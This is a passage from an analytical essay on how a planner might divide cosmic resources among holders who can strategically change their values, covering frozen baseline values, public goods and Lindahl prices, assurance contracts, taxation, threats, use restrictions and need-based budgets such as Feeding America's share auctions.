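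The regulators gave two main reasons for keeping the old dates. If they abandoned control dates, future announcements would encourage companies to fish harder. A later cutoff would also reward companies that had gambled at the expense of those that had heeded the warning. The law required regulators to consider present participation in the fishery, but the court accepted that they had done so and had reasonably given it less weight.

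A planner who divides the galaxies only once has no future control dates to protect, so the argument from reputation no longer applies. Holders would have more reason to doubt that the planner will keep to the date, unless it can make a binding commitment in advance.

### Verifying past values

The planner could go further and run the equal-budget market with the values holders had on the baseline date. Prices would then depend only on those values, so later changes in values couldn't affect the prices. But if the holders trade afterward, they start with particular bundles instead of equal fractions, and a holder could again gain by becoming attached to what it owns.

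The planner also has to know what everyone used to value. The Pacific Fishery Management Council advises fishers to keep records that prove their participation. Past values are much harder to document than landings, which fishers can record fairly easily, and inspecting an agent's present values doesn't reveal them. An agent whose values have changed may even want to destroy the evidence, because its new values would be better served if the planner mistook them for its old ones.

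Forethought's essay on moral public goods considers a frozen list of values because people might stop caring about a shared good to avoid paying for it. Someone designing a deal to fund the good would normally invite only those who care about it. If people's histories can be verified, the designer could instead promise to invite everyone who ever cared, and to let the deal go ahead only if they all accept. Anyone who stopped caring would then refuse and cause the deal to fail, which is a bad outcome by their original values, so nobody gains by changing once the promise is in place.

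But a person can reverse this by changing irreversibly before the designer makes the promise. The designer then knows that this person will refuse the deal, and can save it only by leaving them out. Each side therefore wants to commit first, and Forethought suspects that the problem may have no solution.

A planner can avoid part of this race if it can divide resources without the holders' consent. A holder that changes its values may then dislike the frozen division but cannot stop it. If the division is a bargain that any party can veto, a holder could still commit to values that make it reject any division based on the old values. A baseline date for values therefore requires an authority that can enforce it, as well as trustworthy records.

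### Sincere change and people born later

Frozen values also penalize holders who have honestly changed their minds. In the near-and-far example, A originally values near galaxies at 3 and far ones at 1, and B has the opposite values. Suppose A sincerely comes to share B's values after the baseline date. A market that uses the old values gives A all the near galaxies, now worth 1 to A, and B all the far ones, worth 3 to B. No trade would benefit both, because they now want the same things. If the market used their current values and gave them equal budgets, each would get galaxies worth 2.

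To solve this by exempting sincere changes, the planner would have to know why A changed. In the earlier example of manipulation, A gained most by adopting values almost identical to B's, so a convert and a manipulator would look nearly the same. If the planner freezes only the budgets, it counts the new values of both. The manipulator can then gain up to 0.33, but the convert isn't left with half of what an equal split would provide.

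Shares based on past behavior can also penalize people who improve early. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of legal, economic and political research, finds that allocating shares this way removes the incentive for resource users to cut back before regulation begins. A company that cuts its pollution early may receive fewer permits than one that waits.

Old records also favor people who have since lost interest. According to Courthouse News, the fishing company in the whiting case complained that 34 permits belonged to inactive companies that had abandoned the fishery in 2003. Old records also put newcomers at a disadvantage. Nash cites a man who had worked on a New England fishing boat for 11 years, hoped to buy his own, and objected to a quota system that might have forced him to pay for the right to fish. The halibut and sablefish quotas also excluded people who had only worked on other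 people's vessels.

Almost everyone affected by a division meant to last millions of years would be born after the shares were fixed. If the planner freezes the list of holders, people born later depend on gifts, inheritance or trade. If the planner instead redivides everything equally as new people are added, holders can gain by having more descendants who share their values. For example, if one of 100 holders has four children and the others have none, an equal redivision raises that family's combined share from 1 percent to 5/104, or about 4.8 percent.

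The planner could require children's shares to come from their parents' shares. The family would then keep 1 percent, or 0.2 percent for each of its five members, and nobody could enlarge their side's total by having children. But a child's share would depend on how many siblings and cousins it had. The planner could instead set aside a fifth of the resources for people born later and divide it equally among them. Holders could still compete for that fifth by having more children, but they couldn't reduce the shares others had already received.

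## What if holders care about what others do with their shares?

The no-envy guarantee and the equal-split floor both concern a holder's own bundle. A holder whose values concern the whole world also cares what others do with their galaxies, which no rule about its own share can determine. Such a holder may gain by changing its values even if its budget is fixed and it cannot affect prices.

### A million galaxies

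Forethought's essay on moral public goods describes a hypothetical society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can use their galaxy for something only they value, such as simulations of themselves, or for something everyone values, such as civilizations of happy people. The essay calls the second use a moral public good, which is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit personally. Each person values a galaxy used for the public good a thousandth as much as their own galaxy used privately, and places almost no value on other people's private uses.

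If everyone acts alone, everyone chooses private use and gets a value of 1. If everyone chooses common use, each gets 1,000,000/1,000 = 1,000.

Suppose an organizer plans to offer this deal to everyone who would benefit from it. Before the offer, A modifies itself to stop caring about the common use. A would now refuse to contribute, so the organizer leaves A out and the other 999,999 people go ahead. By its original values, A gets 1 from its own galaxy and almost 1,000 from the others, or about 1,001 in total. But if everyone makes the same change, there is no deal and each gets 1. Everyone owns one galaxy throughout, so the incentive to self-modify doesn't come from changes in budgets.

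A's gain is only 0.1 percent, but A risks very little. A's galaxy would have been worth 0.001 to A in common use, so A benefits if its successor uses the galaxy more than a thousandth as well as A would have. In the earlier market with 20 holders, the successor had to do at least 99.98 percent as well. The other people also lose about 1,000 in total from A's change, a thousand times what A gains.

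The gain can be much larger in percentage terms. In another of Forethought's examples, 10 billion people have $10,000 each, and each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is their spending on basic needs, y is their spending on private projects, and g is everyone's total spending on a common good. People who act alone spend $400 on basic needs and the rest on private projects, for a utility of 260. If they coordinate, each spends $100 on basic needs and $9,900 on the common good, for a utility of 505. Someone who stopped caring beforehand and kept the whole $10,000 would get about 755 by their original values, which is 50 percent more.

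Forethought expects everyone would modify themselves and the deal would collapse. If people change one at a time and can see who has already changed, part of the deal may survive. In the galaxy example, the deal benefits its contributors as long as there are more than 1,000 of them. Once only 1,001 are left, each gets 1.001, and if one more left, the others would have no reason to contribute. By then nearly all of the benefit is gone, and the remaining contributors would rather have been among those who left.

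### Prices that depend on values

In an ordinary market, people who value a good differently can pay the same price and buy different amounts. But everyone gets the same amount of a shared good, so people who value it differently will agree on that amount only if they pay different prices. Economists call these personalized prices Lindahl prices, after Erik Lindahl. In a Lindahl equilibrium, as *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) defines it, each agent has a budget and its own price for each project, and all agents demand the same bundle at those prices. The outcome is efficient, but *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) notes that people have an incentive to misrepresent their preferences, because they pay according to how much they benefit.

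Suppose A and B each have one unit of money. They can keep it for private use or spend it on a shared project that costs 1 per unit. Each has a utility of √(private use · size of project), so at any price each spends half its money on the project. Together they fund one unit, each paying a price of 1/2, and each has a utility of about 0.71.

Now A's values change so that it wants to spend only a quarter of its money on the project. The project shrinks to 3/4 of a unit, A's price falls to 1/3, and B's rises to 2/3. A's utility by its original values rises 6 percent, to √(3/4 · 3/4) = 0.75, while B's falls to 0.61.

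More holders make this problem worse. Suppose N holders have these preferences. If each contributes half its money, the project has size N/2 and each holder's utility is √(N/4). With three or more holders, A does best to lose all interest in the project. It then keeps its whole unit of money, and its utility by its original preferences is √((N − 1)/2), which is higher by a factor of √(2(N − 1)/N).

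| Holders | Gain in the earlier land-and-energy market | Gain with a shared project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 34% |
| 20 | 0.024% | 38% |
| 100 | 0.0009% | 41% |

As others join the market, A's influence on prices shrinks. With Lindahl prices, A's influence on the size of the project also shrinks as others join, but A's own values always determine what A pays. *Partial equilibrium approach to the free rider problem* draws the same contrast between private and public goods.

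Thomson (1979), in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*, compared the Walrasian and Lindahl systems when everyone misreports strategically. With two agents, he found them about equally open to manipulation. In both, honesty is generally not an equilibrium, and the equilibrium outcomes range from the one honest reports would produce to no trade or no public good.

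Thomson also found that the two systems remain similar in large groups if everyone manipulates together. A large market can have equilibria far from the honest outcome, and a large group can have equilibria in which it funds most of the public good. In the public-good equilibria, agents report demands that make everyone's contributions rise and fall together, so if one agent paid less, the others would too, and the project would shrink noticeably.

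Thomson warns against ignoring such equilibria, but they require the agents' reports to fit together in a special way. A holder that changes its values while the others keep theirs can gain much more with a shared good than in a large market.

### Bargaining through someone who cares less

Holders could also bargain over their contributions. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, studies two nations that each divide one unit of resources between a private good and a good that benefits both nations. A decision-maker in each nation appoints an agent to negotiate, and can choose someone with values that differ from their own. This is a form of strategic value modification in which the original decision-maker remains.

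The results depend on who decides each nation's contribution if the talks fail. If the agents sent to negotiate decide, each nation gains by choosing one who cares less about the public good than its decision-maker does. Such an agent would contribute little after a breakdown, so the other side has more to lose if the talks fail and concedes more. When both nations do this, they provide less of the public good than if the decision-makers had negotiated themselves, and both can end up worse off than if they had never bargained.

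If the decision-makers take back control when talks fail, both do at least as well as without bargaining. But they may not choose this safer arrangement. In Segendorff's *Delegation of Bargaining and Power*, the decision-makers choose how much power to give their agents, and in equilibrium they give them full power.

An agent that rewrites its own values takes the greater risk, because nobody with the original values remains to take over if talks fail. It could instead create a separate negotiator with limited powers, but it would then lose the bargaining advantage of being unable to change its mind.

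### The case against voluntary contracts

When many people are involved, the obvious solution is an assurance contract, in which each person agrees to pay only if enough others do. Forethought now doubts that such contracts can reliably fund moral public goods, though it initially hoped they would work once advanced AI made them easier to negotiate and made promises credible.

A contract that requires everyone to sign gives nobody a reason to hold out, but one irrational refusal or one mistake about someone's preferences destroys the deal. A contract that needs only 90 percent of people to sign is less fragile, but people may refuse in the hope that others will pay. Forethought models the 90 percent contract with 1,000 people who each value spending on the common good 1 percent as much as spending on themselves. When everyone is indifferent between signing and refusing, each person signs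 with a probability of about 89.5 percent, and the contract takes effect about a third of the time.

Larger groups don't necessarily do better. If 100 million people value the common good 0.001 percent as much as private spending, a successful contract would give each signer a $900 benefit for a $1 payment. In Forethought's model, such a contract succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts. If they value the common good 0.1 percent as much, the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time, but the benefit to each signer is $90,000.

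Forethought also considers several improvements:

- **Paying people who sign if the contract fails.** This encourages signing a little, but people mainly hold out because they hope the contract will succeed without them.
- **Matching people's contributions.** This requires outside money, which would probably have to come from taxes.
- **Using several rounds, so that people can see who has contributed.** Forethought has looked into this less and thinks that some version might work.

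Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, reach a similar conclusion about decisions that need everyone's consent. If each agent's value for a proposal is known only to that agent and is independent of the others' values, the chance that they approve a worthwhile proposal goes to zero as the number of agents grows.

If an organizer could inspect everyone's values, hidden preferences would no longer be an obstacle, because the organizer could offer a unanimous contract to exactly the people who would accept it. But inspection would also give people a reason to stop caring what others do with their shares, since the organizer could see who had stopped and leave them out of the contract. The organizer could promise to base offers on past values, but people might change their values before the promise is made.

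### Taxation as a fixed obligation

Forethought concludes that taxation is currently the best approach, and sees this as a reason to keep one or a few governments with the power to tax. A commenter discussing *Moral public goods*, the Paul Christiano blog post that introduced the term, likewise argues that compulsion is essential to how states feed the hungry.

A tax that doesn't depend on values removes the incentive to change one's values to avoid contributing, just as a fixed entitlement removes the incentive to change them to get a larger share. Suppose the million galaxy owners vote on whether to tax everyone's galaxy for the common use. If A stops caring about the common use, it still owes the tax if the vote passes. The change can only make the tax less likely to pass, which is worse by A's original values, so A has no reason to make it.

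People may care to different degrees, which a simple vote ignores. A planner could keep each person's basic contribution fixed and ask how much the project is worth to them. Anyone whose answer changes the decision would also pay for the loss this causes the others, as in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments described earlier. Thomson notes that this makes honesty the best policy if everyone's utility is linear in money, and that the money left over per person can become negligible in a large group. According to *Partial equilibrium approach to the free rider problem*, returning that money equally would make honesty only approximately optimal, but closer to optimal as the group grows.

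Both methods make people contribute to things they may not want. Suppose 510,000 of the galaxy owners value the common use and the other 490,000 don't. If the majority taxes everyone's galaxy, each of its members gets 1,000, while everyone else gets nothing instead of the 1 they would have had under an equal split without the tax. If the tax exempts people who don't care, they keep their 1 and each member of the majority gets 510. But then anyone in the majority can gain by ceasing to care. Exempting only the sincerely indifferent would require telling converts from manipulators, which is the problem raised earlier.

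Forethought acknowledges that governments may leave a minority's preferred public goods unfunded while making the minority pay for other people's. It also warns that people may not fund the goods with the widest appeal. For example, someone who values benefits to their own nation 100 times as much as benefits to everyone would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people. Some groups might fund things that others consider bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

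Taxation also helps only if enough people share power. The tax in the galaxy example would benefit nobody if there were fewer than 1,000 owners. Forethought thinks it plausible that people will value private uses thousands or millions of times as much as common ones, and doesn't rule out billions. At least that many people would then have to share power before they would want to fund the common use.

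### Being paid not to do harm

Holders can also care about one another's shares because they abhor how those shares might be used. MacAskill warns that groups could modify themselves to produce things others regard as bad unless those others give them more resources.

Suppose A and B own one galaxy each. Each values its own use of a galaxy at 1 and doesn't care about the other's current use. A then modifies itself to slightly prefer a use that B abhors, which would be worth −2 to B. If B does nothing, it gets 1 − 2 = −1. If B gives A half its galaxy in return for a promise to stick to A's original use, B gets 0.5 and A gets 1.5 by its original values. B would be better off making this deal than doing nothing even if it had to give up its entire galaxy.

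Equal entitlements don't prevent this, because A never claims a larger share. B gives up part of its own because it prefers the deal to what A would otherwise do. A ban on transferring galaxies would block this deal, but A could instead ask B to use its galaxy for A's purposes.

A risks getting nothing by its original values, because its successor goes ahead if B refuses. If A asks for half of B's galaxy, it gains on average only if B is more than two-thirds likely to pay. A bluffer could return to its original plans after a refusal, but B could ignore the bluff if it could inspect A's values. B's best protection is to commit irrevocably, before A changes, never to pay, so each again wants to commit first.

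### How much damage threats could do

Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he complies, Bob is likely to consider the world worse than if Alice had never existed. She could also threaten to destroy something he values, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think specific harms usually give more leverage for the same resources.

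In a footnote, they estimate the damage if people spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out threats. If bad outcomes matter as much as good ones, this lowers the value of the future by at most 2 percentage points, since 99 − 1 = 98. If bad outcomes matter 100 times as much, it could make the future worse than nothing, since 99 − 100 = −1. The 1 percent is an assumption, and they say they have not looked deeply into threats. They add that people with the correct moral view could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carries out a threat, because such people may be less willing to make threats.

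Forethought's essay on moral public goods points out that the ability to coordinate might also make a group easier to threaten. Suppose one galaxy owner threatens to create something that each of the other 999,999 owners would give up at most a thousandth of a galaxy to prevent. Each would prefer that the others contribute, but a government that can tax them all could collect almost 1,000 galaxies for a ransom. Forethought doesn't expect threats to outweigh the benefits of coordination for the people threatened, but says the risk may be worse for those who care most about avoiding bad outcomes.

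### Laws against threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that legal systems already prohibit extortion and blackmail, and that most recognize duress, in which someone signs a contract unwillingly or without a reasonable alternative. But existing laws still allow some threats that would destroy a great deal of value, which suggests to them that it may be hard to define illegal threats objectively. They also doubt that people with different values would all accept and maintain a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

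A threat can look just like moral trade. Ord's vegetarian, for example, is in effect paying her friend not to eat meat, and both are better off. If the friend had started to enjoy meat only to get this offer, the payment would reward strategic value modification. A law against all such payments would remove that reward, but it would also block honest trades, and people who sincerely wanted to do the objectionable thing would do it.

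### Restrictions on use

A planner could instead ban the most harmful uses of resources, whatever a holder's reasons for wanting them. In the example of A and B, A could then no longer demand part of B's galaxy in return for avoiding the use that B values at −2. If the worst remaining use is worth −0.2 to B, B will give up at most a fifth of its galaxy to prevent it. Even if A demanded that much, it would gain on average only if B were more than five-sixths likely to agree. Fixed shares prevent holders from claiming more by changing their values, and restrictions on use limit what they can extort.

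The planner has to write the restrictions without responding to later changes in values, or holders could gain by becoming easier to offend. Suppose two holders, A and B, each value all the near galaxies at 3 and all the far ones at 1. With equal budgets, each gets a bundle worth 2. If A comes to abhor B's plans for near galaxies and the planner bans B from using those galaxies, A gets all the near ones, worth 3 to it, and B gets all the far ones, worth 1.

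A list of banned uses can also do harm if it is too long. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a majority might ban things that it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. Their example is that most rich countries criminalize distributing MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which are arguably not very harmful to society. MacAskill fears that similar bans might rule out the very best things the future could contain.

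A narrow ban on extreme cruelty would probably sacrifice less of what holders want, because few people want cruelty for its own sake. But holders may disagree about what counts as cruelty, as the dispute over wild nature shows, and a rule that bans whatever any holder abhors could rule out another holder's ideal world. The planner would also have to detect violations wherever holders settle, despite the same delays that make deals between galaxies hard to enforce.

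## What is lost by ignoring need and strength of preference?

Equal budgets ignore how much a share matters to its holder, so they can give half of everything to someone who hardly benefits from it.

Suppose A and B divide a uniform resource. A gets 99 percent of its maximum value from the first 1 percent of the stock and the remaining 1 percent evenly from the rest. B's value is proportional to the amount it receives. With equal budgets, each buys half the stock, so A reaches about 99.5 percent of its maximum and B reaches 50 percent. If A took only 1 percent of the stock, both would reach 99 percent. Compared with that split, equal budgets leave B 49 percentage points worse off and A about half a point better off.

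If A had no use for anything beyond the first 1 percent, it would leave most of its money unspent, like the satiated holder described earlier, and B could afford the other 99 percent. But if A benefits even slightly from having more, it spends its whole budget. B has nothing to offer A in exchange for the surplus, since there is only one resource.

### Passing on the surplus

A planner could let A keep only as much of its half as it needs to reach 99 percent of its maximum, and pass the rest to B. But A could then make its share 50 times as large by adopting linear values, because a linear holder would need all of its half. A would gain at most half a percentage point by its original values, but it would also risk very little, since it gains if its successor spends more than a fiftieth of the larger share on things A originally valued. B would fall from 99 percent of its maximum back to 50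 percent.

Holders whose returns diminish more gradually have more to gain. Suppose the planner gives each unit to whoever benefits more from it, measured as a fraction of what the whole stock would be worth to that holder. A holder with utility √x gets a quarter of the stock when its rival has linear utility. If its own utility becomes linear too, the two holders tie for every unit, and an even split gives it half, leaving it 41 percent better off by its original values. Like the rule that equalizes satisfaction, this one rewards a holder for becoming harder to satisfy.

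The planner also needs a way to compare one holder's gains with another's. One option is to measure each gain as a fraction of that holder's maximum, but this counts every holder's maximum equally, however trivial.

### Budgets for moral theories

The closest parallel in philosophy concerns a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd imagines a banker who plans to donate most of her earnings. She is 60 percent confident in a theory that favors global health charities and 40 percent confident in one that favors helping future generations. Lloyd thinks she should split her donations 60 to 40.

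A popular alternative is to score each option by each theory, weight the scores by credence, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose that, under each theory, a dollar for its favored cause is worth five dollars for the other. Moving 1 percent of the donations to global health then raises one theory's score by 4 and lowers the other's by 4, so the weighted total rises by 0.6 · 4 − 0.4 · 4 = 0.8. Each further percent adds the same amount, so under this method she should give everything to global health.

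Lloyd's property rights theory treats each moral theory as an economic agent that owns a share of a decision-maker's resources in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. These agents can spend their shares as they like, trade, and sign contracts with one another, and the decision-maker should do whatever results from their choices. Lloyd argues that moral theories compete for the decision-maker's money much as people compete for scarce goods. Societies can deal with scarcity by giving everyone a fair share of property and letting them trade, which benefits everyone under ideal conditions.

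Lloyd contrasts this with a proposal that the theories bargain under Nash's rule, with a lottery to decide if they fail to agree. If the health theory has square-root utility and the other theory has linear utility, the health theory gets only 50 percent of the money. He sees no reason why a theory's share should depend on its attitude to risk.

Trade gives each theory the most influence over the choices it ranks as most important. In one of Lloyd's examples, two theories are each entitled to half of each of two successive 100-unit budgets. One theory places most weight on how the first budget is spent, and the other on how the second is spent. If each theory directs its own half of both budgets, the result is worth 750 by both theories' standards. If each instead directs all of the budget it gives more weight, the result is worth 1,100 by both.

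This reflects how much one decision matters compared with another according to the same theory, but not how much is at stake according to that theory compared with a rival. If the banker shifted her credence from one theory to a version of it on which everything matters 100 times as much, the other theory would determine her choices much less often under the weighted-score approach. Under Lloyd's theory, nothing would change, which he recognizes as a possible objection.

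Lloyd replies that moral theories have no common unit for comparing stakes. Suppose one theory ranks outcomes by total happiness and another by average happiness, and a unit of each counts equally. If the population grew from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halved, the stakes would be 12 billion times higher on the first theory than on the second. A different exchange rate could fix this case, but it would give the average theory implausibly high stakes in others, such as adding a billion people while lowering average happiness by 0.1 percent. Lloyd admits that he has no decisive argument against all such comparisons.

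His reply is less convincing when the holders are people. If one person were starving and another wanted a second garden, few would accept that nobody can compare their needs.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant develop the theory further in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They call a simple proportional split "objectionably insensitive to the stakes" because it ignores the combined effect of the shares. In their example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mine shaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves the animals inside it, blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, and partly blocking both saves none. Someone torn between a theory that favors saving the giraffes and one that favors saving the canaries would, under a proportional split, partly block both shafts. Bargaining between the theories would lead to blocking neither, which ranks higher under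 both theories than tossing a coin over which shaft to block.

The bargaining rule is scale invariant, so multiplying one theory's stakes by ten still makes no difference. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider this a virtue. They imagine a donor who is almost certain that she should fund malaria prevention, but has a tiny credence in a religion that promises to save souls from eternal damnation. If the size of the stakes counted, that tiny credence could determine all her giving.

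This protection is even more important among holders that can choose their values because a holder, unlike a moral theory, could adopt values with astronomical stakes to get a larger share. A planner therefore has a reason to ignore stakes even if comparing them makes sense.

### Food banks with budgets based on need

A planner can still give larger budgets to holders with greater needs if it measures need by facts the holders cannot choose. Feeding America, a US nonprofit that distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks, has used such a system since 2005. Prendergast (2017), a member of the group that designed the system, describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*.

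Before 2005, Feeding America offered each truckload to the food bank that had received the least relative to its need. It treated all kinds of food alike. It also knew little about what food banks already had, because about three quarters of their food came from elsewhere. The designers' favorite example was an offer of potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

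Food banks now bid for truckloads of food with an artificial currency called shares, and the highest sealed bid wins. Every night, Feeding America redistributes the spent shares. Each food bank's portion depends on its "Goal Factor", which is based roughly on the number of poor people in its area. The designers rejected real money because it would have favored food banks that were good at raising funds. According to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025), the auctions still take place twice a day.

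This comes close to an equal budget for every person in need. A food bank cannot get more shares by coming to prefer cereal to carrots. But it can still gain by strategically bidding less than a load is worth to it, because winners pay what they bid.

The auctions showed large differences in what food banks wanted. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food-rich banks, which already had plenty of staples, bought smaller amounts of more expensive food and left more of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. Compared with the old system, food-poor banks got 66 percent more of the cheaper foods and 10 percent more of the expensive ones.

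In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) estimates that the reallocation made the food 21 percent more valuable, a gain of $115 million a year. In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate the old system and found a larger gain, equivalent to 32.7 percent more food. On average, 87.9 percent of food banks were better off. Both estimates mainly support letting food banks choose, because the old system already used the Goal Factor to decide how much food each should get.

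Prendergast suggests that food-rich banks may leave shares unspent because they have to pay for transport. Similarly, in the example of A and B, if taking more than 1 percent of the resource were more trouble to A than it was worth, A would stop there and leave the rest for B. A would gain nothing by becoming harder to satisfy, because it was always free to take its half.

Some of Feeding America's other adjustments depend on what food banks do. Once a food bank has accumulated 200,000 shares, it receives no more, because it doesn't seem to need them. A food bank near the limit therefore has a reason to buy food it barely wants.

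Food banks can also sell food from other donors in the auctions. Prendergast (2016), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, explains that the designers taxed these sales at 10 percent because they saw selling as a sign of plenty. They had considered statistical measures, such as whether an area had large food producers, but found too many exceptions. The tax gives food banks a reason to keep food that others need more. Altmann reports that the food banks that rely most on the auctions almost never sell their surplus, and attributes this partly to the tax.

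The designers also set up an appeals committee for needs the formula missed, such as those caused by a natural disaster. The committee could raise a food bank's Goal Factor by up to 50 percent for up to three years. By 2017 no food bank had appealed, so there is no evidence of how well the committee could tell real hardship from exaggeration.

### Changing values or changing budgets

Equal budgets can also produce unequal results for different social groups. In *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact*, Peysakhovich and Kroer compare two ways to correct this.

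The first is to alter people's reported values before running the market, so that both groups appear to have the same range of tastes. Both groups then receive the same mix of goods, but people can gain by lying, however large the market. Suppose two groups of equal size share two equally plentiful goods, films and books. Eighty percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second prefer films. After the correction, half of each group gets films, so 30 percent of the first group get books even though they prefer films. Any of them could get films by claiming to like them more. In a test using real film ratings, this correction also made the division 5 to 10 percent worse on several measures of efficiency and fairness.

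The second correction leaves values unchanged and raises the budget of everyone in the worse-off group until both groups have the same average utility. Peysakhovich and Kroer prove that this correction is strategyproof in the large. A member can raise the group's budget by understating how much they benefit from the goods, but they share the increase with the whole group.

To see how much this protects against, suppose two groups of 100 people share 200 units of one resource, and each unit gives anyone who receives it a utility of 1. Each person receives one unit. If one member of a group comes to get half as much utility from each unit, everyone in that group receives about 0.25 percent more of the resource. If all 100 members change in the same way, each receives a third more.

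The study's experiment includes a change of this kind. The real ratings produced only a small gap between men and women, so the researchers multiplied one group's values by 0.75 to create a gap of about 25 percent, then raised that group's budget to close it. The multiplication would not have changed the outcome of an ordinary equal-budget market. The second correction is therefore safe against individuals in large groups, but not against a group whose members all change their values together. It also requires that people cannot switch groups, since anyone in the group with the smaller budget could gain by switching.

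### A test for safe adjustments

An adjustment to budgets is safe only if holders cannot alter the measured fact it depends on by changing their values. If holders can coordinate, they must also be unable to alter that fact by changing their values together.

The test also covers indirect effects. Suppose a planner gives larger budgets to poorer holders. An agent that comes to value giving its money away will soon be poor and qualify for more. If the money goes to allies who share its original values, the agent gains. A disability from birth would pass the test among people today. But if holders could redesign their bodies, the planner would have to rely on records from before they had any reason to do so.

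An adjustment can pass the test without being fair. Date of birth passes, for example, but is only weakly related to need. Better measures of need often depend on what holders choose to do, which is why Feeding America's designers settled for taxing sales.

If A and B differ only in their values, no adjustment that passes the test can help B. B's linear values make its claim seem stronger, but A could adopt linear values too. The planner could use the values A and B held at a baseline date, despite the problems of records and sincere change, or accept some manipulation. Otherwise, B must rely on A's generosity. A would lose only half a percentage point by giving up its surplus, so even slight goodwill toward B might be enough. But if several holders hoped for the gift, they would have a reason to adopt whatever values A would most like to support.
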